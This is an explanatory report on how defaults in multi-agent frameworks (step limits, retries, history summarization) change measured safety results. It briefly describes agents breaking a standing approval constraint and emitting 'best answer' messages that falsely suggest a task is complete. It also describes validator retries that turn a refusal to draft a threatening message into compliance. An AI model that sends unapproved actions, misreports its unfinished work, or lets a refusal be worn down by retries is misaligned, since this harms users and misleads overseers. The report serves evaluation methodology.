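# Default settings in multi-agent AI frameworks and their effect on safety results

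## What does an agent framework decide when the developer does not?

A language model takes in text and produces text. To read a file, search the web or send an email, it needs a tool, which is separate software that carries out the action and returns the result as text. A language-model agent is a model with tools and a task to finish. An orchestration framework is a software library that runs one or more agents, passes messages between them and calls their tools. People use widely known frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph to build products and run experiments.

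Every framework has many settings, and a developer writing a short program sets only a few of them. For each of the others, the framework uses a default value or behaviour. Defaults determine, for instance, how long an agent may keep working and whether the model can still read the user's first instruction. Researchers who test how safely agents behave usually run them inside these frameworks, so the defaults are part of the test conditions even if nobody records them. The scaffold, which is the code around a model, including the prompts, can change the model's safety score.

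### The agent loop

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the framework has to resend all the information it needs for the task each time. The framework sends this as a list of messages, called the message history, containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the results of its tools.

LangChain's *LangGraph*, a package description from 2024, works through the example of an agent with one search tool that is asked about the weather in San Francisco. The framework adds the question to the history and calls the model. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the input to give it. The framework runs the search itself, appends the result (60 degrees and foggy) to the history and calls the model again with the updated history. The second reply is plain text without a tool call, so the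 loop ends and the user gets an answer.

In outline, with capitals at the points where a default acts:

```
history = [instructions, request]
loop:
    if history is too long:
        history = drop_oldest(history)      # TRUNCATE
        or history = summarize(history)     # SUMMARIZE
    reply = call_model(history)             # RETRY, if the call fails
    append reply to history
    if reply has no tool call, or steps = limit:
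        return reply                        # STOP
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)      # RETRY, here too
    if the tool failed:
        result = error text, or nothing, or end the run   # REPORT
    append result to history
```

A run ends when it meets a termination condition, which in the weather example is a reply without a tool call. Frameworks usually add a step limit, a cap on model calls, turns or graph steps. In a retry, code repeats a failed call or task without the model deciding to, and the model may receive no sign of the first attempt. When a tool fails, the framework can raise an exception (an error signal that halts the program unless other code catches it), pass the error to the model as text, or hide it.

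The remaining two defaults concern length. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run can exceed it. The framework can then truncate the history by dropping messages, usually the oldest, or summarize it by replacing old messages with a shorter text that a model writes. Both methods are called compaction. Either way, the next call contains a different account of the task from the previous call, and the new account may not show that anything is missing.

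When there are several agents, each runs a loop like this, and an outer loop selects which agent goes next. The outer loop has its own stopping rule. One agent's final answer becomes another entry in the next agent's history.

### Three frameworks and their descendants

AutoGen began as a research project at Microsoft Research. Its agents work on a task by sending one another messages instead of following a fixed sequence of steps, as an ordinary program does. *Beyond AutoGen*, a promotional piece by AG2, the group that continues the original code, describes this conversation between agents as the core of the design. In AutoGen's best-known arrangement, the group chat, several agents take turns in one conversation.

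CrewAI is built around roles and tasks. CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent* explains that every agent must have a role, a goal and a backstory, which shape its behaviour. For example, a researcher agent might collect information and a writer agent might turn it into prose. An agent can also hand work to another agent if the developer allows delegation.

LangGraph, made by LangChain, leaves more to the developer, who lays the program out as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool run or an ordinary function, and the edges fix which step may follow which. All the steps read and update a shared state that normally holds the message history. LangChain describes LangGraph as low-level and prescribes no prompts or agent architecture for it. Developers who want a ready-made agent can get one from LangChain's other libraries. LangGraph used to supply one itself, `create_react_agent`,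 which LangChain has deprecated in favour of `create_agent` in the LangChain library. Deep Agents (the package `deepagents`) is another option, with its own file tools and summarization. An experiment "in LangGraph" may therefore have run on the bare graph or on any of these three agents, each with its own defaults.

*Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) surveyed these and several other frameworks. It rated AutoGen and LangGraph among the strongest in built-in guardrails, which check what an agent outputs or does, and found only partial support for them in CrewAI. The survey compared features rather than how agents behave in practice, and all three frameworks have changed since.

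AutoGen has changed the most, as Microsoft has put it into maintenance mode. Microsoft first promised to continue bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. In a later notice in its *AutoGen* repository, Microsoft rules out new features, leaves management to the community and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft (2025) introduced that framework on October 1, combining AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its library for connecting models to business systems. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 on April 3. The teams behind AutoGen and Semantic Kernel built the new framework, which Microsoft calls the direct successor to both.

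AG2 is a second project descended from AutoGen, and two of AutoGen's creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, administer it with volunteers from several organizations. According to AG2's *Release History*, the framework that came from AutoGen is now called AG2 Classic and gets only critical and security fixes, while a redesigned framework took over the name AG2 at version 1.0. Programs written for Classic still load it under the name `autogen`. The release history also gives `autogen` as the package name, but the page for AG2 1.3.4 directs Classic users to `ag2-classic`, so it is unclear which name to install it by. If a paper reports using "AutoGen" without a version or package name, the software could be any version of Microsoft's library, or AG2 Classic.

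CrewAI and LangGraph are both under active development. CrewAI 1.15.29 removed an older version of the code that runs the agent loop and changed how every agent handles long conversations, large tool results and repeated tool calls. LangGraph reached version 1.0 in October 2025 and 1.2 in May 2026. LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) came out on November 20, the fifth release that month.

### When a default is hidden

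A default is hidden when it affects a result and the people reporting that result don't mention it, even if the framework documents it. For example, CrewAI explains that its agents summarize the earlier conversation when a request is too long for the context window, and warns that a summary can lose details such as exact quotes. A study that names only CrewAI and the model leaves this default hidden.

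CrewAI looks up the size of a model's context window in a bundled catalogue. If the model isn't listed, CrewAI uses a general default, which may be far below the real size, and summarization then starts much earlier. Suppose a researcher compares a well-known model with an obscure one and leaves every setting at its default. The obscure model may be working from summaries while the well-known one still reads the full history, which could cause a difference between their scores.

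Some defaults are visible only in source code. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a post on LangChain's forum, the user rkauf described raising LangGraph's step limit in an app. The new limit worked on a local machine but had no effect once the app ran on LangChain's deployment service. By reading LangGraph's code, rkauf found an environment variable (a setting outside the program itself) that should have changed the default, but the deployment ignored that too. This is one user's account, but if it is right, anyone who read the published program would have seen a limit that was not in force.

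Defaults also change between versions. LangChain altered the step limit of `create_agent` in version 1.2.14, but the single line about it in the release notes gives neither the old value nor the new one. LangChain's *Changelog* gives more detail on Deep Agents. In version 0.7.0, from July 2026, LangChain emptied the base prompt and made the planning tool optional, among other cuts, and the input for one turn of the default agent fell from 5,395 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 1,895. LangChain found no loss of quality on its own evaluation suite. That is some reassurance that the agent still does its work, but it does not show whether safety scores from before July still hold.

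Moving to a successor framework has the same effect on a larger scale. According to Microsoft's migration guide, AutoGen's `AssistantAgent` takes a single turn unless the developer raises a setting, whereas `Agent` in the new framework keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer, subject to safeguards against infinite loops. The old agent also keeps its conversation history between calls, while the new one starts afresh each time unless the developer supplies a session to store it. A researcher who ports an experiment line by line could therefore change when the agent stops and cause it to lose, at the second call, an instruction the user gave in the first.

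### Failure, harm and a team that sends email

In this example, two agents handle a company's email. The writer drafts messages, and the sender checks each draft and has the tool that sends it. Before they begin, the user says to ask before sending anything to an address outside the company. This is a standing constraint, meaning that it applies to the whole run. The user then has the team go through a long thread about a late delivery and reply to everyone waiting for an answer. Most of these people are colleagues, but one is a supplier with an address outside the company.

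A run is a failure if the team does not do the task, for example if the supplier never gets a reply or the run ends with a draft still unsent. A run causes harm if the team does something forbidden or damaging, such as writing to the supplier without asking the user. The violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent does what a standing constraint forbids. It has to be counted separately from failures because either can happen without the other. If the supplier gets a courteous, accurate reply that the user never approved, the run is a violation, but a test that scores only finished work would record a success. A run that halts at the first tool error is a failure but violates no constraint.

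In this team, the constraint exists only as text in the message history, so it works only while the model receives and follows it. A developer could instead put the constraint in a tool's code, where losing old messages cannot remove it. For example, the package page for AG2 includes a teaching agent whose publishing tool stops to ask a person and publishes only if the answer begins with "y". Approval mechanisms also have defaults. LangChain recommends that new agents pause once per tool call, and plans to make this the default in its next major release.

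A single setting can reduce failures while raising the risk of harm. Until version 0.7.0 of Deep Agents, the tool for writing files returned an error when a file of the same name already existed. Now it overwrites the file. An agent that picks a name already in use no longer gets stuck, so more tasks should finish, but the old file's contents are lost. If the writer saves a new draft over one that the user has already approved, the sender may send the supplier a text that nobody approved. LangChain gives no figures for how often either effect occurs. CrewAI gives none for its switch for long histories, which can have the opposite effects, increasing failures and lowering the risk of harm.

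With that switch on, as it is by default, CrewAI summarizes and the run continues. If the developer turns it off, a request that is too long stops the run with an error. CrewAI suggests this for legal, medical and financial work, where losing a detail could do harm. In the email team, it would keep the sender from writing to the supplier based on a summary that has lost the instruction to ask. But the team would also never finish a thread long enough to fill the window, and the colleagues further down the thread would get no reply. The program that runs the team may shut down too, because Python's usual `except Exception` handler does not catch this error.

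## When does a run stop, and what happens at the limit?

A single agent's run normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The framework does not check whether the task is done, so a question ends the run just as an answer does. If the sender in the email team writes "May I send this to the supplier?" without calling a tool, the loop stops. In an automated test with nobody to reply, only the text of that last message shows whether the sender stopped to ask or finished its work.

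*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) describes such a case from tests of three frameworks on programming tasks. The user wanted the agents to check some data for a linear relationship. The planning agent asked for permission to use a linear analysis, which the task description already specified, and the run halted. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, which is fair for that task, but in the email team the user demanded that the agents stop to ask.

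A conversation between several agents needs a separate rule for ending, because each message prompts another. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of runaway loops, names two such rules in AutoGen. These are a turn limit, `max_turns`, and a function, `is_termination_msg`, that checks whether a message should end the conversation, for instance by searching for a stop phrase the developer has told the agents to write when they finish. If no agent writes the phrase, the agents can go on exchanging messages after the work is done. If the function accepts the phrase anywhere in a message, a draft that quotes it can end the run too early.

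In LangGraph, the developer's graph determines when a run ends. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the framework runs a graph in rounds called super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while nodes that run in sequence have separate ones. The run ends when no nodes are active and no messages are in transit between them.

A run can also end when an exception stops the program or when the run reaches a limit on steps or time. Of all the ways a run can end, reaching a limit depends most on default settings.

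### The default limits

| Setting | Default | Date of the evidence | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, `max_iter` | 20 iterations per agent | June 2026 (CrewAI's *Agents*) | The agent must give its best answer |
| CrewAI, `max_execution_time` | No time limit | June 2026 | Does not arise unless the developer sets a limit |
| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | 25 super-steps | August 2025 (LangChain); see below for 2026 | LangGraph raises `GraphRecursionError` |
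| AutoGen, `AssistantAgent` | One turn | Microsoft's guide for moving to its new framework | The agent's turn ends |

The single turn in the last row applies to one AutoGen agent, and a team of agents can run much longer. Hou and colleagues counted a framework's default limit as a valid bound wherever it covered the loop, but still found 22 loops in AutoGen programs without an effective bound. Developers therefore cannot assume that AutoGen will stop every conversation.

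CrewAI's documentation lists the default of `max_iter` as 20, both in its table of settings and in a sample program that spells out every default. Secondary guides list it as 15 or 25. The documentation has no version number, so those figures may come from other versions or be mistakes. Two of CrewAI's other samples raise the limit, one to 30 for complex planning and one to 50 for long documents. A developer who starts from either sample has a higher limit than one who keeps the default, but both might describe their agent as a standard CrewAI agent.

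LangGraph's limit is documented in more places. In March 2025, LangChain made the default adjustable through an environment variable, according to NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10*. A reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes the line of source code that sets the limit to 25 if the variable is absent. Two users reported reaching that limit in October 2025. rkauf had set the limit to 100, but the deployed app still stopped at 25. UK59, in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, reported an error that began "Recursion limit of 25 reached without hitting a stop condition." The release notes for `create_agent` don't give this figure.

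The other figure, 1,000, appears in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the help page for this error, and in LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. Both pages give it as an example of how to raise the limit, not as the default. In August 2025, an earlier copy of the help page, LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, used 100 in its example. Readers could easily mistake either number for the default.

Whether the default is still 25 in the newest releases is less certain. In July 2026 LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* described a minimum of 25 as matching LangGraph's default, and in August LangChain's *recursion_limit* gave 25 for `langchain-core`, the library on which LangGraph builds. However, NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.4* lists a March 2026 fix for a "default sentinel collision" in the recursion limit. A sentinel is a value that code interprets as "the developer set nothing", and a collision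 occurs when a developer deliberately sets that same value. The mix-up would be harmless if the chosen value and the default were both 25. It matters only if they differ, either because LangChain had raised LangGraph's default or because someone had changed it through the environment variable. A researcher using a 2026 version should check the value in the installed code.

Where the minimum of 25 steps applies, the software rejects any lower limit and uses the next configured value or the default, so a cautious developer who sets a limit of 10 steps will not get it.

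### What one step contains

The limits also count different things. CrewAI's applies to each agent separately, while LangGraph's applies to one execution of the whole graph. LangGraph's limit counts super-steps, and 25 super-steps are not necessarily 25 model calls or actions.

nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, raised this on LangChain's forum in 2026. With a limit of 50, an agent had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without an error. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out the explanation from the source code of LangChain's JavaScript version. Each model call takes one super-step. Each round of tool calls also takes one, however many tools run side by side in it. The agent had probably bundled its 60 tool calls into about 16 rounds, which makes some 33 to 35 super-steps in all.

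Developers can attach extra code, known as middleware, to an agent. Middleware that runs as its own node before or after a model call uses up a super-step each time, and middleware that merely wraps the call uses none. With N model calls, B such nodes around every model call and A nodes that run once at the start or end of the run, pawel-twardziak's count simplifies to:

```
super-steps = A + N × (B + 2)
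```

A plain agent with a limit of 50 can therefore make 25 model calls. Adding one node before each model call and one at the start of the run lowers the maximum to 16. If the same formula holds at a limit of 25, a plain agent can make 12 model calls, and an agent with one added node per call can make 8.

This could mislead a safety experiment. Suppose a researcher compares a plain agent with one that has a safety monitor, and builds the monitor as a node that runs before each model call. The monitored agent can then make a third fewer model calls before it reaches the limit. In runs that reach the limit, the monitored agent would have less opportunity to do harm even if the monitor never blocked anything.

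The limit also doesn't cap the number of actions within a round. An agent that emails 20 people through 20 parallel tool calls uses one super-step. LangChain offers separate limits for model calls and tool calls, and pawel-twardziak recommends using those to control a run and setting the recursion limit far higher as a last resort.

### An error or a best answer

When a LangGraph run reaches its limit, the caller gets an exception instead of a result and loses the messages written so far, unless the developer has arranged to keep them. The developer can stream the state, so that the program receives a copy after each super-step, or use a checkpointer, which saves the state as the run proceeds. A checkpointer also lets the developer resume the run under a higher limit, in which case the agent takes more steps in total than the limit given in the program.

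The exception doesn't undo what the agents have already done. If the sender emailed the supplier in the ninth super-step and the run failed in the twenty-fifth, the supplier still has the email. Whether a study counts that violation depends on how its scoring code handles failed runs. Suppose 20 of 100 runs hit the limit, and the agent broke the constraint in 6 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. The violation rate across all runs is 14%, but it falls to 10% (8 of 80) if the scoring code discards runs that raised an exception.

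When a CrewAI agent reaches its iteration limit, it must give its best answer, and the program continues with that answer. This suits a research task, where an incomplete summary is better than none. It is riskier in the email team, where a sender that has answered only six of nine colleagues must write a closing message that may read as if the work were finished. A test that scores only that message could record a success, and another agent that receives it could start the next task with false information about the last one.

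So the same stuck agent could count as a failure in LangGraph and as a success in CrewAI. To avoid this, a study would have to record why each run ended and check the actual outcome, for example by looking in the outbox.

Developers can set LangChain's separate limit on tool calls to raise an error or end the run cleanly, according to a reply to Jewells in *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*. By default, the framework instead adds an error message to the history and lets the model continue, so a developer who sets this limit but changes no other settings has not set a point at which the run must stop.

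### How a limit changes measured harm

A longer run gives an agent more chances to do something harmful. If the chance of a harmful act is *p* at every step, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such act in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%:

| Steps in the run | Runs with at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 12 | 11.4% |
| 15 | 14.0% |
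| 20 | 18.2% |
| 25 | 22.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The table is a calculation, not a finding about any real agent. It shows how far a default could move a result while the model's behaviour at each step stays the same. The three figures reported for CrewAI's limit (15, 20 and 25) would give harm rates from 14.0% to 22.2%. The rows for 8 and 12 steps correspond to the monitored and unmonitored agents above, so a monitor that did nothing would appear to prevent about a third of the harm. The last row uses the number of model calls that a plain agent could make under a LangGraph limit of 1,000.

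The calculation assumes that every run continues to the limit, but most useful runs end sooner. Suppose half of them finish the task in 8 steps and the other half get stuck and use every step available. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 then increases the harm rate from 8.6% to 15.0%, or by about 6 percentage points, which is half the increase in the table. If all the runs finish in 8 steps, raising the limit doesn't change the harm rate.

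The steps of a real run are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that repeats the same harmless search 15 times adds almost no risk, but one that keeps meeting an obstacle may try ways around it, including forbidden ones. A higher limit might even reduce harm in some runs by giving an agent time to repair damage it has done. Only an experiment that varies the limit and counts harmful acts could show which of these effects is larger.

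Lu and colleagues varied the maximum number of iterations in TaskWeaver, a framework that turns a user's request into a plan and then into code, but they measured success rather than harm. Their benchmark had 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling, and a run succeeded only if its output matched the correct answer exactly. No task succeeded with a limit of 1 or 2 iterations. The success rate rose steeply between 3 and 10 for both of the models they used, and hardly rose beyond 10.

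Separately, they compared TaskWeaver with AutoGen and with MetaGPT, which organizes its agents like a software company:

| Framework | Success with GPT-4o | Success with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| MetaGPT | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| AutoGen 0.2.36 | 38.2% | 50.0% |

These rates do not isolate the effect of a step limit, because the frameworks also differ in prompts, division of labour and much else. The gap between TaskWeaver and AutoGen on GPT-4o is four of the 34 tasks. The models date from 2024 and this version of AutoGen belongs to the old series, so the figures are of historical interest. Current agents may need far more than 10 iterations for the tasks people give them.

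Once extra iterations stop adding successes, most of the additional steps go to runs that will fail anyway. In one failure that Lu and colleagues describe, a stray space in the name of a data column made the agent's lookup fail. Its second strategy returned an empty table, and it kept failing until it ran out of attempts. The wasted steps only took extra time in this benchmark, but for an agent that can send email, each one would be another chance to send the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues suggest that frameworks should detect repeated, unresolved errors and stop the run before it reaches the limit.

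### Loops that no limit covers

Developers often have trouble getting agents to stop. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 8,710 GitHub discussions from agent projects, had GPT-4 summarize them and sorted the problems into categories. Task termination accounted for 21.63% of what they call failures. Their introduction gives 25.6%, but that may be a mistake, because they later report 25.61% for connections to outside services. In about 8% of cases, tools or agents called one another repeatedly until the system enforced an iteration limit.

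These are shares of the problems that developers wrote about, not of failed agent runs. Developers may go to a forum when they see an unfamiliar exception, but they may never notice that a confidently worded answer is incomplete. The discussions therefore probably underrepresent runs that end at a limit without raising an error.

Hou and colleagues looked for the problem in source code instead. They gathered 6,549 Python applications from GitHub, each built with one or more of eight agent frameworks, and analysed them without running them, using a tool called IAL-Scan. The tool first translates each framework's commands into common terms, so that an edge in a LangGraph graph and a conversation in AutoGen both become links from one step to the next. It then searches the links for cycles. It keeps a cycle if each pass makes a costly call, such as a call to a model, or adds to the stored state,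 unless an effective bound covers the cycle.

This left 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model GPT-5.5 cut them to 74, and two of the researchers examined each one independently. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. LangGraph programs contained 23 of these, AutoGen programs 22 and CrewAI programs 4. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry that could repeat forever. Another 16 were cycles of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

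All eight frameworks have some way to limit a run, but in many of these loops the limit applies to the wrong part of the program. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a cap on its turns, inside a larger loop in which an evaluator can send the work back. The cap applies to each attempt separately, and the number of attempts is unlimited.

NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant` contains another loop. One function calls the model and checks whether the reply contains a tool call or usable text. If it contains neither, the function adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. The function receives a shared state and returns an update to it, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, all of these calls take place within one super-step, so LangGraph's counter does not increase.

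A loop's exit may also depend entirely on the model's output. In the project `bisheng`, the code keeps calling a model for as long as the model's replies request tools, and each web search makes the history longer. Hou and colleagues do not accept this exit as a bound, since nothing in the code guarantees that the model will stop requesting tools. Of the 68 loops, 26 depended on the model in this way.

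The paper treats default limits as bounds, and one of its false alarms was a program that a default limit of three iterations turned out to protect. LangGraph applies its recursion limit to every graph, so a cycle between nodes should end in `GraphRecursionError` without any action by the developer. The paper does not explain why the limit would fail to cover such a cycle, although loops inside a single node do escape it. Some of the 23 LangGraph cases may be less dangerous than the word "infinite" suggests.

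The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but this does not measure how often agents get out of control, because Hou and colleagues showed only that the projects' code permits an endless loop, not that one ever occurred. The true number of such flaws is also likely to be higher. The researchers checked the alerts of two other methods and found seven loops that their tool had missed, and when they ran the tool twice more, it found 64 and 60 of the 68 loops. The main consequences they recorded were running up costs and tying up the model service, which apply to 65 of the loops. They mention repeated outside actions as a further danger but do not count them.

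The loop counts also don't establish that LangGraph and AutoGen are the least safe choices. The two account for 45 of the 68 loops, but Hou and colleagues do not report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework. Data from Wang and colleagues cannot fill this gap because their two measures of usage differ widely. Their collection has 26 projects labeled LangGraph and 22 labeled AutoGen, but they also list 33,400 GitHub projects that depend on LangGraph and 3,900 that depend on AutoGen. If the 6,549 projects used the frameworks in the same proportions as the labeled projects, the two would have similar rates of unbounded loops, but if the proportions matched the dependency counts, AutoGen's rate would be about eight times LangGraph's.

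## What is repeated when a call fails?

Many failures in network software are brief. A server is overloaded for a second or a connection drops, and the same request succeeds a moment later. Programs therefore retry failed calls automatically, usually up to a limit, unlike the endless retries that Hou and colleagues found. In an agent program, code can retry a call at several levels before any error reaches the model.

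A failed call can be repeated at several levels. At the lowest, the model provider's client, the library that sends each request to the model over the internet, resends the request. The framework may put a wrapper around the client that also repeats failed model calls. These repeats take time and cost money but change nothing outside the program, because a model call only produces text. At the next level, the framework can rerun a tool or a graph node, which also repeats any effects it has outside the program. At the top level, a program can restart the whole task. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of the interfaces between agents and tools, records resending a request separately from repeating the action. After a timeout, two interfaces might both resend the request while only one prevents the action from happening twice.

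### The default number of retries

| Setting | On by default? | Attempts in total | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, `max_retry_limit` | Yes | 3 | Not specified |
| LangGraph, `RetryPolicy` | No | 3 | A graph node |
| LangChain, tool retry | No | 3 | A tool call |
| LangChain, model retry | No | 3 | A model call |

LangGraph and LangChain both allow up to three attempts by default, but their settings count them differently. LangGraph's `max_attempts` is 3 and includes the first attempt, according to LangChain's *RetryPolicy*. The `max_retries` setting in LangChain's *ModelRetryMiddleware* is 2 and excludes the first attempt. A developer who copies a 3 from the first setting into the second gets up to four attempts.

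CrewAI describes `max_retry_limit` only as the number of retries after an error, so a retry could repeat a single call or the whole task. For the email team, repeating a model call produces another draft, but repeating the task could send another email.

LangGraph retries a node only if the developer supplies a policy, according to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*. The policy covers most exceptions, including node timeouts, but not common programming errors. A developer can set a single policy for all nodes in a graph, but LangChain notes that nested graphs do not inherit that policy.

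LangChain's tool retry is off until a developer adds it, and it then covers every tool unless the developer names particular ones. A developer who adds it for an unreliable web search without naming particular tools therefore also turns on retries for any tool that sends email. In AutoGen, retries of model calls depend on the developer's choice of model client, so a researcher has to check the installed version of that client.

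Retries at different levels multiply. Suppose the sender's email tool reaches the mail server through a library that retries twice, and that LangChain's tool retry and the policy on the graph node each do the same. The library makes three attempts before it reports a failure. The tool retry runs the tool three times, which makes nine attempts, and the node's policy can repeat all nine three times:

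```
attempts = (retries + 1)^levels = (2 + 1)^3 = 27
```

A failing call can be attempted 27 times only if each level raises an exception that the next level retries. LangChain's tool retry doesn't do this by default. When its attempts run out, it returns an error message instead, so the node finishes normally and the count stops at nine. If the developer sets it to raise the exception, all 27 attempts are possible. They can all happen within one super-step, so LangGraph's step limit doesn't prevent them.

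### When the first attempt worked

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout alone does not establish that an action failed. Suppose the sender calls its email tool and the mail server delivers the message to the supplier, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The tool reports a timeout. The retry sends a second copy and receives a confirmation. The message history now contains one tool call and one success, although the supplier has two emails.

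When a node times out, LangGraph discards what that attempt wrote to the shared state and then applies the retry policy. If the node contained the whole sender agent, the discarded writes could include the record of an email that the user never approved. A test that reads only the final history would miss the violation.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often automatic retries duplicate actions. The experiments ran in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, including mail, with faults such as lost confirmations. A grader checked a record of what the services had done, so it did not depend on the agents' own accounts. In one comparison, Li added a layer that retried timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors up to three times, in imitation of common client defaults. The table gives the share of runs that completed the task with every required action done exactly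 once:

| Model | Without the retry layer | With the retry layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 48% |
| All four | 72% | 50% |

This experiment changed one setting and kept the same tasks and faults, so the retry layer caused the drop. In Li's main experiment, which had no such layer, the stronger models usually checked whether a write had gone through before they repeated it, and they duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose confirmation was lost. Automatic retries repeat the write before the model can check. They also shrink the gap between the best and worst models from 20 percentage points to 3, so a researcher who tested these models under such a default could conclude that they are about equally careful.

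The retry layer could look like an improvement on an ordinary benchmark, because nearly every run still completed its task while the model's average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6 and the simulated time fell from 1.7 minutes to 0.7. Li also tried a narrower rule that retried only rate-limit and "service unavailable" errors, which in LIMBO always mean that nothing has happened yet. Under that rule, each model scored within one point of its result without retries.

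Li injected a fault into every run behind the 50% figure, so it doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) varied the frequency of faults in 300 simulated runs of a LangGraph agent. Agents that retried directly duplicated an action in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and the fault level. When code checked the outcome before any retry, the range was 0% to 20%. On an invoicing task with frequent faults, agents that retried directly succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. However, their prompt also told the model to retry without checking, so the results don't isolate the effect of retries made by code.

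A service can protect against duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated. If the service has already acted on a request with that key, it does not act again. When Li let every simulated service accept keys, without the automatic retry layer, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The mail service in the standard version of LIMBO does not accept these keys.

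Programs can also repeat actions when they restart after a crash. In simulations reported in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), replaying an interrupted action repeated its effect in 117 of 200 cases without safeguards and in none of 200 with them. The safeguards included a permanent log of actions, keys, and a check of the outside system after a crash. Without that last check, no effect was repeated, but in all 100 crashes that followed an action, the program could not determine whether the action had taken place. The fully protected version handled about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the least protected one.

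### Repeating a whole task

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) reports on repeated tasks in a working platform where agents write, test and repair software. The platform delegates a task to an agent and may later retry or resume it. The platform's developers recorded 147 incidents as they diagnosed them. They confirmed the cause in most cases by undoing the fix and reproducing the failure.

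Each attempt edits a protected copy of the project's files, so a retried task does not commit its file changes twice. This protection does not cover other effects, including database writes, package installations and calls to model providers. In one incident, it also did not cover a service's event log, which accumulated 21 events over six attempts. (The paper gives three events per attempt, which would make 18, and does not account for the other three.) A test that expected exactly one event failed because of entries left by earlier attempts. The service was correct and had not sent anything twice, so no repair to its code could have made the test pass.

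Shaikh and colleagues also explain why keys are hard to apply to agents. In an ordinary program, a developer can attach a key to each payment or email in the code. An agent chooses its actions during the run, so the developer doesn't know in advance which ones will need a key. The second attempt may also differ from the first. If the email team restarts its task, the writer may word the message differently, and a key calculated from the text won't match. The supplier then gets two emails about the same delivery.

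The study has no control group and covers a single platform, whose builders diagnosed the failures themselves. They tended to log the failures they found interesting. The log shows that such failures occur, but it gives no rate of duplicated actions, and the team has not yet built the record of past effects that it proposes as a remedy. Shaikh and colleagues also list diagnoses they later withdrew. In one, they suspected that a retry mechanism was missing, but it had been triggered twice in the run they were examining. Someone who knows an agent only from a published paper is even less likely to notice that a retry mechanism is active.

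### What retries prevent

Without retries, long runs would often fail for trivial reasons. If each model call has an independent 5% chance of a brief failure, a run of 25 calls has only a 28% chance of finishing. Allowing two retries per call raises that chance to 99.7%.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that simulates such failures. It intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model and injects faults, such as server errors, timeouts, and empty or truncated replies. The project tested five agent systems with four models and 65 kinds of fault. Averaged over the faults, the share of tasks solved on the first try fell by up to about 50 percentage points. MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed pipeline, lost 48.6 points on a programming benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AutoGen lost 19.4.

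According to AgentChaos, agents detect and retry crashes such as server errors and timeouts. Truncated replies did the most damage, because they look like valid output and so don't trigger a retry. This suggests that retries help only with failures that produce an error. AgentChaos doesn't show how much they help, because it reports no comparison of the same agent with retries on and off.

AgentChaos also concludes that the design of an agent system, not the model, determines how well it withstands faults, and that the systems rank the same with all four models. Its figures only partly support this. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the order of the other systems varies. AutoGen lost more than a system called EvoMAC with Claude and less with the other three models.

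Nested retries have some value under one of the fault patterns, in which the first three calls fail and later ones succeed. A client that retries twice would give up after the third call, just before the service recovered. A second level of retries would make a fourth call, which would succeed.

Retries can also raise the violation rate in a safety test, because a run that would have crashed before the sender wrote to the supplier can continue and break the constraint.

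### Retried refusals

Many programs require the model to reply in a fixed format, for example with separate fields for an email's recipient and text. A validator is code that checks the format and requests another reply if it is wrong. Suppose the writer's task in a safety test is to draft a threatening message to the supplier, and the model refuses in plain English. The refusal lacks the required fields, so the validator treats it as invalid output and calls the model again.

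If the model refuses 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of a refusal on all three attempts is 0.6³, or 21.6%:

| Retries | Runs that end in a refusal | Runs that produce the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 78.4% |

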